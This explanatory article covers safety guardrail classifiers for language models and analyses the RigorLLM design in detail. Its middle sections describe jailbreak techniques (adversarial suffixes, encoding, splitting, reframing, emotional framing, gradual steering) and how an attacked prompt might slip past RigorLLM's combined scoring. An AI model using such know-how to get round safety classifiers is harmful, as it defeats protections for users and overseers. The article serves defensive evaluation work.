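# Guardrail classifiers for language models: how RigorLLM works and where guardrails fail

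## What does a guardrail do, and how is it judged?

A guardrail is a separate check around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It reads the text going into or coming out of the model and blocks what it classifies as harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon. The model it protects is called the target model. Companies already train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that draw out harmful answers. Jailbreaks are a large part of the reason for adding a guardrail.

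According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), most language models in production use have two safety classifiers, one for requests and one for replies. Guardrail designs range from lists of forbidden phrases to language models that only label text. Some systems combine methods. RigorLLM (Yuan et al., 2024), for example, uses both a language model's verdict and a comparison with stored examples.

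### One prompt, from question to reply

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America, an example *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses to illustrate the safety classifier of the same name. The chatbot's developer has installed NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit that connects checks of this kind to a chatbot. The developer names one check for input and one for output in a configuration file (NVIDIA, *Llama-Guard Integration*).

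The question goes to Llama Guard first. The toolkit converts the classifier's verdict into a value, allowed or not allowed, and a list of any rules the text breaks. If the value is "not allowed", a fixed rule makes the chatbot refuse, and the target model never receives the prompt. The tiger question passes because asking how to buy an animal is harmless.

In the illustration, the target model then replies that the user should go to the zoo and steal one. The output check reads this reply along with the question and labels it unsafe, in the category of criminal planning, so the user gets a refusal instead.

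An input check alone would have missed this. Lenin and colleagues give more realistic cases. A question about a pesticide's toxicity can lead to an answer that becomes a recipe for poison several paragraphs in. A target model may also read web pages and documents, which can contain instructions the user never wrote.

Most chatbots show a reply as they generate it, so the user may read the harmful part before an output check on the finished text can flag it. Holding the reply back until it is complete avoids this but makes every user wait. Streaming guardrails score each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears and cut the reply off when the score gets too high. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and HaloGuard 2.0 both work this way. HaloGuard 2.0 adds 0.37 milliseconds per token when it monitors 64 replies at once on a single H100, a high-end AI chip.

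Blocking is only one possible response to a flag. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an earlier guardrail for inputs, also mentions logging the prompt, routing it differently and escalating it for review. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free classification service, adds action against the accounts of users who submit flagged content. Developers can have that service score a prompt and its reply in the same request that generates the reply, but OpenAI warns that the target model still generates normally. The application therefore has to check the scores and act on them before it shows anything.

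Using a guardrail differs from training the target model to refuse. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so the same computation that would have produced an answer produces a refusal instead. A guardrail leaves the weights unchanged. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, counts this as an advantage. A company that rents a model it cannot retrain can still put a guardrail in front of it. Most large developers use both training and guardrails, a combination that OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes as "defense in depth".

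*PGuard* (2026) distinguishes external guardrails, which run a separate safety model, from "native" ones, which use the target model's internal activity. Native guardrails need access to that activity, which customers who use a closed model over the internet do not have.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

The simplest guardrails apply fixed rules, such as blocking any prompt that contains a listed phrase or fits a certain pattern. These rules are fast and anyone can inspect them, but dangerous words also have innocent uses. Lenin and colleagues found that even a trained classifier had trouble with "coke" the drink and "kill the lights", and a word list cannot distinguish such uses from harmful ones. A subtler rule blocks text with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model. Gibberish has high perplexity, so the rule catches attacks that append gibberish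 to a request. Wang and colleagues note that it is limited to attacks of that sort, since a jailbreak in fluent English has low perplexity.

Trained text classifiers replace the rules with examples. People label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two groups. OpenAI points out that the policy itself is never given to the classifier, so changing the policy means new labels and new training. The classifier outputs a set of scores. Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit for moderating online comments, gives the probability that readers will perceive a text as toxic, insulting, profane or threatening, with separate scores for severe toxicity and attacks on identity. OpenAI's moderation service covered eleven categories when Inan and colleagues tested it in 2023, including hate, self-harm and violence.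 According to OpenAI's *Moderations*, it now returns a score for each category and one overall flag. Inan and colleagues reduced the category scores to a single number by taking the highest, so a text that scores 0.1 for hate and 0.8 for violence counts as 0.8 harmful.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool. Small classifiers are still viable, however. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents one that is competitive with models 23 to 90 times its size and processes 16 times as much text in the same time.

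Guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned, that is, trained further, to label text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard set the pattern. Inan and colleagues at Meta started from Llama 2, a general model with seven billion parameters (another word for weights). Their in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and replies, and three quarters of these went into the fine-tuning. Each time Llama Guard runs, it receives a text with four parts:

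- a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what each one covers;
- an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's;
- the conversation;
- the format that the answer must take.

The output starts with one token, "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, such as O3 for criminal planning.

The one-word verdict conceals a number. Before a language model emits a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of "unsafe" in first position serves as a harm score. *Shieldstral* (2026), the report on a guard model from the French company Mistral, spells out a version of the arithmetic. Shieldstral receives a yes-or-no question about a text, for instance whether it promotes violence. The model produces raw scores for the two possible answers, $z_{yes}$ and $z_{no}$,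 and the software converts them into

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

If "yes" is ahead by 2 points, *s* is 0.88. If the two are level, *s* is 0.5, which is also Shieldstral's threshold between the answers.

Since the categories are part of the input, a developer can rewrite them without retraining the guard model. That only works if the model has learned to judge text by the listed categories. To teach this, Inan and colleagues took some training examples, deleted the category that the text violated, and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model that had only memorised what bad text looks like would get those examples wrong.

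The fourth design adds reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a text, and writes out how the policy applies to the text before giving a verdict. Developers can read this reasoning when a verdict looks odd. The policy can be about anything. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. In March 2026, the company also published *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, a set of ready-made policies for products with teenage users.

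Reasoning takes time and computing power, however, and does not always improve accuracy. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) built a guard model for NVIDIA with a direct mode and a reasoning mode, and found that reasoning did not consistently improve the verdicts. They recommend the direct mode wherever speed matters and the reasoning mode for audits. Within OpenAI, small, fast classifiers pick out text that touches on a sensitive subject such as biology, and a reasoning model examines only that text. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing in some launches.

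A developer can also ask a general model, rather than a specialised one, whether a text is harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared both kinds, testing 33 systems from 17 developers. The guard model Qwen3Guard flagged 94.9% of plainly worded harmful requests, and gpt-oss-120b, a general model from OpenAI, flagged 93.5%. The difference was not statistically significant. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per prompt and gpt-oss-120b took 0.72. The general models mostly did better on jailbreaks, but they were slower there too.

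### Guard models in use in 2026

Meta's newest guard model is Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from 2025; *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that catalogues guard models by size and year, lists no later Meta model. Llama Guard 4 accepts images as well as text, and still outputs a safety label followed by any violated categories, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, announced in September 2025 (Qwen, 2025), comes in three sizes up to 8 billion parameters. It has an intermediate label, "controversial", and a separate version for streaming. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard followed a month later in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

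The rest are from 2026. IBM included new guard models in its Granite 4.1 family. Granite Guardian 4.1, which runs with or without reasoning, dates from April according to Ollama, a service that distributes open models. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) appeared on August 4, the paper on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 appeared the same month, and HaloGuard 2.0 came out in November. These three models are small, with 3 billion, 4 billion and 0.8 billion parameters respectively. Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, both from 2024, still serve as baselines in most comparisons.

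### Counting hits and false alarms

A guardrail blocks text when its score is above a threshold. Shieldstral sets the threshold at 0.5, while *PGuard* tunes its thresholds on examples kept separate from the final test. HaloGuard 2.0 uses two thresholds and stops a reply when a single token scores at least 0.975 or when two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold catches short harmful answers, and the lower one catches replies that gradually become harmful.

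Once the threshold is fixed, every text in a test falls into one of four categories. The counts here are from a hypothetical test of 1,000 texts.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful texts that the guardrail flags. If it flags 90 out of 100 harmful texts, its recall is 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. If it flags 45 out of 900 harmless texts, that rate is 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. In this example, 90 of the 135 flagged texts are harmful, so precision is 67%.

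F1 combines precision and detection rate into one figure. It is twice their product divided by their sum, which in this case gives 0.77. F1 is low if either precision or detection rate is low. A guardrail that flags everything would have a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.55, but the F1 would be only 0.18.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful texts through. The same guardrail might then catch only 70 of the harmful texts but flag just 9 harmless ones, so its detection rate falls to 70%, its false positive rate falls to 1%, and its precision rises to 89%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed text does compared with wrongly blocking a customer.

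For this reason Inan and colleagues prefer a measure that covers all thresholds at once. They plot precision against detection rate at each threshold and measure the area under the resulting precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of harmful texts in the test. On data that their own team had labelled, Llama Guard scored 0.945, OpenAI's service 0.764 and Perspective 0.728. On OpenAI's data, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher than Llama Guard, 0.856 to 0.847. Much of Llama Guard's lead on the first dataset therefore probably comes from being tested against its own team's definition of harm. Perspective, for example, has no category for illegal weapons. When Inan and colleagues added a few examples for each of OpenAI's categories to Llama Guard's input, its score on OpenAI's data rose to 0.872.

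Precision and F1 depend on what share of the test is harmful, while detection rate and false positive rate do not. Waibl and colleagues' set of plainly worded requests contains 1,100 harmful texts and 300 harmless ones. On that mix, a guardrail with the table's detection rate of 90% and false positive rate of 5% would have a precision of 98.5% and an F1 of 0.94. If the same guardrail screened prompts to a chatbot where one in a hundred was harmful, its precision would fall to 15% and its F1 to 0.26, and most of its flags would land on innocent users. An F1 from a benchmark is fine for ranking guardrails on that benchmark, but it poorly predicts what users will experience.

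A detection rate on its own can be just as misleading. In Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the commercial detector Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Many of those prompts were harmless requests written in a jailbreak format, which the researchers counted as harmless because they were measuring intent. Lakera Guard would therefore flag a smaller share of ordinary harmless traffic. A researcher who thinks anything in a jailbreak format should be blocked would count these prompts as harmful, and Lakera Guard would score much better.

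### Why an attack has to succeed twice

None of these measures records whether anyone came to harm. A prompt can slip past the guardrail and then meet a refusal from the target model. Wang and colleagues write the condition for a successful attack as a conjunction:

$$\text{Assess}(\text{prompt}) = \text{allow} \;\land\; \text{Judge}(\text{reply}, \text{goal}) = \text{true}$$

An attack on a guarded model succeeds if the guardrail lets the prompt through and the model's reply does what the attacker wanted. In practice, another classifier has to determine whether the reply does so. If the guardrail checks the output instead, it must let the reply through. If there are guardrails on both the input and the output, the attack must pass both and still get a harmful answer. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that meet all of these conditions. Wang and colleagues also report a pass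 guardrail rate, the share of attacks that get past the guardrail whether or not they get a harmful answer, which can be far higher.

Multiplying the guardrail's miss rate by the target model's failure rate predicts how many attacks will succeed only if the two kinds of failure are unrelated. Suppose a guardrail passes 20 jailbreaks out of 100, and the target model without any guardrail gives harmful answers to 30 of the same 100. If the failures are unrelated, about 6 attacks will succeed. But they may well be related. A disguise that gets past the guardrail might also work on the target model, in which case as many as 20 attacks could succeed. Fewer than 6 could succeed if requests so scrambled that the guardrail fails to recognise them are also unintelligible to the target model. Finding the actual number requires testing the guardrail and the model together.

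Many well-known jailbreak benchmarks contain no guardrail. Waibl and colleagues point out that JailbreakBench and HarmBench measure whether a target model refuses. Researchers sometimes feed prompts from these benchmarks to a guardrail and report how many it catches. But attackers often refined those prompts against one particular model, so the result partly reflects that model's weaknesses. BELLS-O tests only detection, without checking whether a jailbreak would have worked on any model.

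### Kinds of adversarial prompt

An attacker can add an adversarial suffix to an unchanged harmful request. The suffix is a string that an automated search has found to make a model misjudge the text. Encoding hides the words, for instance in a cipher or in a language that safety training has barely covered. Splitting divides the request into parts that each look harmless. Reframing leaves the words readable but gives the request a respectable purpose. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested guard models with harmful requests presented as research or corporate work. Emotional framing surrounds the request with sincere or feigned feeling, such as grief or desperation. Gradual steering begins with an innocent conversation and moves it towards the harmful subject over several turns.

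These attacks place different demands on a guardrail. A perplexity rule may be enough to catch a gibberish suffix, but it is no use against reframing, where the text is ordinary prose and only the purpose is false. Emotional framing is hard to judge because a person in real distress may write much the same words as someone who is pretending. Gradual steering is hard to catch by checking one message at a time, since each message can be acceptable by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore class guardrails by whether they examine single tokens, a whole prompt or reply, or the entire conversation.

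## How does RigorLLM decide whether a prompt is harmful?

Guard models are language models, so a string that makes a chatbot answer a harmful request can also make a guard model label that request safe. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed *RigorLLM* to resist such strings. They considered classifiers like Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service inadequate because these recognise only the categories people labelled for them and miss harms such as fraud.

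RigorLLM therefore supplements the guard model's judgement by comparing the prompt with labelled examples. It turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like coordinates on a map, with texts of similar meaning close together. It then checks the labels of the *k* stored examples nearest to the prompt, a method called k-nearest neighbours (kNN).

The kNN classifier needs examples that cover the embedding space well, but collections of harmful prompts are small and less varied than what people type. A few hundred examples leave large gaps, and a new harmful prompt may fall into one. Much of RigorLLM is designed to fill these gaps before deployment.

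Once that preparation is complete, each prompt goes through four steps:

1. The software appends a fixed string, the safe suffix, to the prompt.
2. A language model writes several paraphrases and summaries of the prompt.
3. kNN and Llama Guard each score every version.
4. The software averages each method's scores, combines the two averages, and compares the result with a threshold.

The preparation, which Yuan and colleagues call "training", produces a larger set of stored embeddings and one string of text. It does not change any model's weights.

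### The stored examples

RigorLLM sorts text into 21 categories, 20 harmful and one benign. Eleven of the harmful categories come from HEx-PHI, a dataset that *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) based on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. The dataset contains 30 harmful instructions for each of 11 prohibited uses, and RigorLLM stores all 330. The prohibited uses range from the exploitation of children to tailored financial advice, so "harmful" here partly means prohibited by a company's rules.

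Another eight categories, with 129 prompts, come from OpenAI's moderation dataset. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the dataset and the company's moderation system in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. The last harmful category, toxicity, comes from 1,000 records of ToxicChat. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) gathered real queries to an open-source chatbot because earlier work on detecting toxicity had relied mostly on social media posts. Yuan and colleagues call both samples validation data and tested RigorLLM on other prompts from the same two datasets, so its stored examples resemble its test prompts more closely than they would resemble a new product's traffic.

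For the benign category, Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 80 from MT-Bench. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a set of about 113,000 question-answer pairs based on Wikipedia, designed so that answering requires facts from more than one document. MT-Bench, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), has ten questions in each of eight areas, including writing, roleplay and mathematics.

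About 93% of these 1,080 harmless instructions are thus encyclopaedia questions. Few of them are likely to resemble the harmless prompts that are hardest for guardrails to classify, such as a question about how toxic a pesticide is. If the only stored texts about poison are harmful, a harmless question about poison will have harmful neighbours.

### Filling the gaps with Langevin dynamics

Yuan and colleagues generate new points on the map instead of having a language model write additional harmful prompts. They use a method from *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022). Qin and colleagues developed it to make a language model write text that meets several requirements at once, such as a sentence that connects a given story opening to a given ending.

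The method starts with a function $f_i(x)$ for each requirement *i*, which is higher the better a text *x* meets it. The energy of the text is the weighted sum of these functions with the sign reversed:

$$E(x) = -\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x)$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ sets how much requirement *i* counts. Low energy means that the text meets the requirements well. The energies also define a probability for every text:

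$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

Here *Z* is the sum of $e^{-E(x)}$ over all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A text with an energy 1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Computing *Z* is hopeless because there are far too many possible texts. Langevin dynamics draws samples without it. It starts from some point and repeats one update:

$$x^{(n+1)} = x^{(n)} - \eta \nabla E(x^{(n)}) + \epsilon^{(n)}$$

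In this formula, $x^{(n)}$ is the sample after *n* steps. The gradient $\nabla E$ points in the direction in which energy rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the sample toward lower energy. The step size $\eta$ sets how far this moves the sample. The last term, $\epsilon^{(n)}$, is random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and a spread set by $\sigma$.

Suppose *x* were a single number with energy $(x-3)^2/2$, which is lowest at 3. Starting from 0, the gradient is −3, and a step size of 0.1 moves *x* to 0.3. If the noise is −0.1, *x* ends the step at 0.2. After many steps, *x* hovers around 3 without settling exactly there. Yuan and colleagues add noise because they want many different examples, not the same best one each time. Qin and colleagues lower $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.01 during a run, so the sample explores widely at first and settles towards the end. RigorLLM also changes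 $\sigma$ on a schedule, over 1,000 steps.

Text, however, cannot change in small steps. There is nothing between the words "cat" and "dog", so there is no gradient to follow. Qin and colleagues therefore use a soft sequence, in which each position holds a score for every token in the vocabulary instead of one chosen token. Softmax, the formula that Shieldstral applies to its two raw scores, turns these scores into probabilities. With a vocabulary of three words and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores can change by any amount, however small, so the gradient exists.

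RigorLLM uses two requirements. The similarity constraint keeps a generated example close to the real examples of one harmful category:

$$f_{sim}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{e_x \cdot e_{y_j}}{\|e_x\| \, \|e_{y_j}\|}$$

The texts $y_1$ to $y_J$ are the collected examples of that category, $e_x$ is the embedding of the generated text, and $e_{y_j}$ is the embedding of example *j*. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

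Because the formula adds up the similarities to all the examples, the middle of a category scores higher than its edges. If a category has two examples whose embeddings are at right angles, an exact copy of either scores 1 + 0 = 1, while a point halfway between them scores about 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. The similarity constraint therefore pulls generated examples into the space between known ones, which should help with prompts that mix or reword them. It gives no reason to expect the generated examples to cover kinds of harm that nobody collected, though Yuan and colleagues motivate the whole step partly by the difference between collected data and real-world harm.

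The fluency constraint keeps the soft sequence close to plausible language:

$$f_{flu}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{CE}\big(p_{LM}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\ \text{softmax}(x_t)\big)$$

*T* is the number of positions, $x_t$ holds the scores at position *t*, and $x_{<t}$ holds the scores at all earlier positions. $p_{LM}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})$ is the set of probabilities that a reference model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, predicts for position *t*. CE stands for cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of probabilities matches another. Suppose the reference model gives "mat" a probability of 0.7 and "floor" 0.3. A soft sequence with the same probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.61, while one that gives "mat" 0.1 and "floor" 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 1.64. Because of the minus sign in the formula, the higher cross-entropy produces a lower fluency score.

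Qin and colleagues finish by converting the soft sequence back into words. Picking the top-scoring token at each position can produce clumsy text, so they choose from a shortlist of likely tokens that a language model proposes for each position. Yuan and colleagues skip this step in RigorLLM because kNN only needs an embedding, which the text encoder can compute directly from the probabilities. This also avoids the errors that decoding would add.

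The drawback of this saving is that nobody can read the generated examples to check whether they are harmful. Their labels depend on the assumption that anything near a category's harmful examples also belongs to that category. This assumption is weakest where harmless prompts about the same subject are nearby.

RigorLLM also generates examples only for the harmful categories. The version behind its main results has 100 per category, or 2,000 in all. Where harmful and benign text overlap, the larger number of harmful points makes a harmful verdict more likely.

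### The safe suffix

The next component is a countermeasure to adversarial suffixes. Yuan and colleagues look for a string with the opposite effect, and they look for both at once:

$$\min_{s_{safe}} \ \max_{s_{adv}} \ p_{LM}(\text{consent} \mid s \oplus s_{adv} \oplus s_{safe})$$

The user's request is *s*, the adversarial suffix is $s_{adv}$, and the safe suffix is $s_{safe}$. The symbol $\oplus$ joins strings. "Consent" means a reply that opens with a word of agreement, a sign that the model is about to comply, and $p_{LM}$ is the probability of such an opening.

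This is called a minimax problem. The inner part finds the adversarial suffix that raises the probability of consent the most, and the outer part picks the safe suffix that keeps this worst case as low as possible. For example, suppose that with one safe suffix, the model consents with probability 0.02 under one attack and 0.40 under another, while with a second safe suffix, it consents with probability 0.25 under both. The first suffix has the lower average, but an attacker would use the more effective attack. The minimax rule therefore picks the second suffix, because its worst case is 0.25 rather than 0.40.

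The search alternates between the adversarial string and the safe suffix, improving one while the other stays fixed, for 10,000 steps in total. Yuan and colleagues then discard the adversarial string and keep the safe suffix. They say that searching for the safe suffix alone can also help, but they expect a suffix optimised against an adversarial string to generalise better. Because the search covers only a tiny part of all possible strings, the formula describes their aim and does not guarantee any limit on what an attack can achieve.

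RigorLLM also optimises the suffix on one model and uses it with another. The search ran on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and made Vicuna less likely to agree to a request. RigorLLM then uses the suffix with Llama Guard, which outputs "safe" or "unsafe". A suffix that makes a chatbot less compliant may not make a guard model more likely to output "unsafe", and only tests can show whether it does.

The objective also has no term for harmless prompts. It rewards only a lower probability of consent, yet RigorLLM appends the suffix to every prompt, including harmless ones. A suffix that made models more likely to refuse any prompt, harmful or not, would still score well.

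### Several versions of the same prompt

RigorLLM next has a language model write *m* paraphrases and summaries of the prompt, $s_1$ to $s_m$. The guardrail scores these along with $s_0$, the prompt with its safe suffix. For its main results, RigorLLM uses three rewrites.

Yuan and colleagues average the scores of several wordings of a prompt to reduce uncertainty. This makes the result depend less on accidents of wording, which can affect any single score. Rewriting should be especially useful against adversarial suffixes, which rely on an exact sequence of characters. A summary that keeps the request and drops the gibberish is much easier for the guard model to classify.

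But the model that rewrites the prompt is also a language model, so it shares the weakness that RigorLLM is supposed to make up for. It has to read the attack to summarise it, and it could be misled into answering the prompt or could refuse to repeat a harmful request.

### Scoring by neighbours

RigorLLM places a prompt on the map by running it through Llama Guard and taking the hidden state of the last token. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a language model computes for a token on the way to its output. The last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt because the model computes it using all the earlier tokens.

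kNN then finds the *k* nearest stored embeddings, real or generated, and gives a probability for each of the 21 categories. Yuan and colleagues do not spell out the conversion from neighbours to probabilities. The simplest way is to count. A preprint of the paper sets *k* to 16, so a prompt with 15 harmful neighbours and one benign neighbour would have a harm score of 15/16, or 0.938.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the kNN step should withstand attacks that fool Llama Guard, because an adversarial suffix changes how a model responds without changing what the request means. The target model must still understand the request, or its answer would be of no use to the attacker. The attacked prompt should therefore stay close to the original in embedding space, among the same harmful neighbours. They also cite earlier work on the robustness of kNN classifiers.

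The argument is reasonable, but the embeddings come from the same network that the attack is meant to fool. RigorLLM's two judgements share almost all of their computation and differ in how they use the result. Llama Guard turns its last hidden state into one word, and an attack may only need to change that word from "unsafe" to "safe". kNN uses the whole hidden state, so an attack has to move the prompt far in embedding space. An attacker who aimed for that larger shift could in principle make both scores wrong with one string.

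### Scoring by guard model

RigorLLM also uses Llama Guard as a classifier. It takes the probability that Llama Guard gives to each harmful category and assigns the rest to the benign category. For example, if violence gets 0.5, hate gets 0.2 and the other harmful categories get 0, benign gets 0.3.

RigorLLM's subtraction requires a single prediction across all the categories. Llama Guard can also score one category at a time. Inan and colleagues do this by listing a single category in the input, reading off the probability of the first token, and repeating this for each category. But scores from separate runs can add up to more than 1. A text with 0.7 for violence and 0.6 for criminal planning would have a benign score of −0.3.

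### Combining the scores

RigorLLM averages each method's probabilities over all versions of the prompt. For kNN, Yuan and colleagues write this as

$$p_{knn}(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=0}^{m} q_{knn}(s_i)$$

where $q_{knn}(s_i)$ is the list of category probabilities for version *i*. The formula for Llama Guard is the same, with $q_{llm}$ in place of $q_{knn}$.

Both formulas wrongly divide by *m*, although the sum runs from 0 to *m* and so has *m* + 1 terms. If an attack disguises the original prompt so that its harm score is 0.1, and its three rewrites score 0.9 each, the total is 2.8. Dividing by 4 gives the correct average, 0.70, while dividing by 3 gives 0.93. If all four versions scored 0.9, the printed formula would give 1.2, which cannot be a probability.

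The division by *m* is most likely a misprint, since the text describes the result as an average. If the software did divide by *m*, then with three rewrites every score would be a third too high, and a threshold of 0.5 would behave like one of 0.375. The ranking of prompts, and therefore the AUPRC, would stay the same, but the guardrail would block a different set of prompts.

The two averages then go into a weighted sum:

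$$p(s) = \alpha \, p_{knn}(s) + (1 - \alpha) \, p_{llm}(s)$$

The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where only Llama Guard counts, to 1, where only kNN does. To name a category, RigorLLM picks the one with the highest combined probability. To decide between safe and unsafe, it adds the probabilities of all harmful categories and flags the prompt if the total exceeds the threshold $p_0$.

The two rules can give different results. Suppose violence has a probability of 0.35, hate 0.25 and benign 0.40. Benign is the most probable category, but the harmful categories add up to 0.60, so with a threshold of 0.5 the prompt counts as unsafe. This makes sense for a guardrail, because it can be fairly clear that a text is harmful even when it is unclear which harmful category it belongs to.

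NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit has a feature that uses neighbours without adding scores. It looks up similar examples and puts them into the input of a language model, which then classifies the request. Yuan and colleagues supplied this feature with 200 harmful requests as examples and tested it on a harmful request with an adversarial string attached. The lookup returned examples of people asking about misinformation, but the language model still classified the request as an ordinary task. In RigorLLM, the kNN score is added directly to the sum, so a misled language model cannot discard it.

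The weight $\alpha$ sets how much kNN counts relative to Llama Guard. In the conference paper, Yuan and colleagues report choosing *k* and $\alpha$ by grid search, which means trying out a range of values, but they do not give the values they chose. The preprint gives a different weight for each test: 0.23 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, 0.87 on ToxicChat and 0.5 on AdvBench, the set of harmful requests used in the tests with adversarial suffixes. RigorLLM therefore relies mostly on Llama Guard in the first test and almost entirely on kNN in the second, and a developer with a new product would not know in advance which weight to use.

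### One attacked prompt in numbers

Yuan and colleagues follow one harmful request through the system. The request falls under criminal planning in Llama Guard's rules, but it has an adversarial string attached. Without the safe suffix, Llama Guard gives "unsafe" a probability of only 0.073 and would let the prompt through, while kNN gives 0.938, which matches 15 of 16 neighbours being harmful. With the safe suffix, Llama Guard's score rises to 0.202 and kNN's to 1.0.

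The paper does not state the weight it used for this example. With equal weights, the combined score without the safe suffix is

$$0.5 \times 0.938 + 0.5 \times 0.073 \approx 0.51$$

and with the suffix it is

$$0.5 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.202 \approx 0.60$$

At a threshold of 0.5, RigorLLM blocks the prompt with or without the safe suffix, but only narrowly without it. Llama Guard's score with the suffix is 0.202, so it would still have allowed the prompt on its own. Most of the combined score comes from kNN.

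The other two weights in the preprint lead to quite different results for the same prompt.

| Weight on kNN ($\alpha$) | Without safe suffix | With safe suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

With the weight chosen for OpenAI's dataset, the attack gets past a threshold of 0.5 with or without the safe suffix. RigorLLM catches this prompt only if the weight on kNN is at least 0.49 without the suffix, or 0.37 with it. In this example, the safe suffix mainly widens the range of $\alpha$ that catches the attack.

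## What did RigorLLM's own tests show, and what did they leave untested?

Yuan and colleagues compared RigorLLM with OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, NeMo Guardrails and Llama Guard. They ran all five on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless prompts, then on harmful requests with and without attacks.

### Ordinary prompts

The first collection was the part of OpenAI's moderation dataset that RigorLLM had not stored. It contained 1,551 prompts, 522 of them harmful. The second was 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat, 223 of them toxic.

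| | RigorLLM | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service | Perspective | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, OpenAI data | 0.791 | 0.738 | 0.765 | 0.695 | 0.579 |
| F1, ToxicChat | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.221 | 0.267 | 0.513 |
| AUPRC, OpenAI data | 0.841 | 0.816 | 0.836 | 0.757 | – |
| AUPRC, ToxicChat | 0.869 | 0.798 | 0.716 | 0.636 | – |

NeMo Guardrails has no AUPRC because it answers only yes or no.

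RigorLLM came first on every measure, but its lead was much larger on ToxicChat than on OpenAI's data. According to the paper's introduction, RigorLLM improved F1 on ToxicChat by 23% over the best competitor. This is a relative improvement, from Llama Guard's 0.609 to RigorLLM's 0.749, which is an absolute difference of 14 points. On OpenAI's data, RigorLLM's F1 was less than 3 points higher than that of OpenAI's service.

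Yuan and colleagues do not report precision and detection rate separately, so the number of false alarms is unknown. If the two were equal, RigorLLM would have flagged about 413 of the 522 harmful prompts in OpenAI's data and about 109 of the 1,029 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 11%. Under the same assumption, the false positive rate on ToxicChat would be 7%.

Part of RigorLLM's lead in F1 comes from the choice of thresholds. Yuan and colleagues left OpenAI's service and Perspective at 0.5. On ToxicChat, OpenAI's service has a very low F1 but an AUPRC of 0.716, so it ranked toxic prompts above harmless ones fairly well and gave most toxic prompts scores below 0.5. A lower threshold would have raised its F1 considerably. Yuan and colleagues chose RigorLLM's *k* and kNN weight to get the best performance, but they do not say which data they used, and they do not give its threshold.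 If they chose the settings on the test prompts, RigorLLM's scores are somewhat too high.

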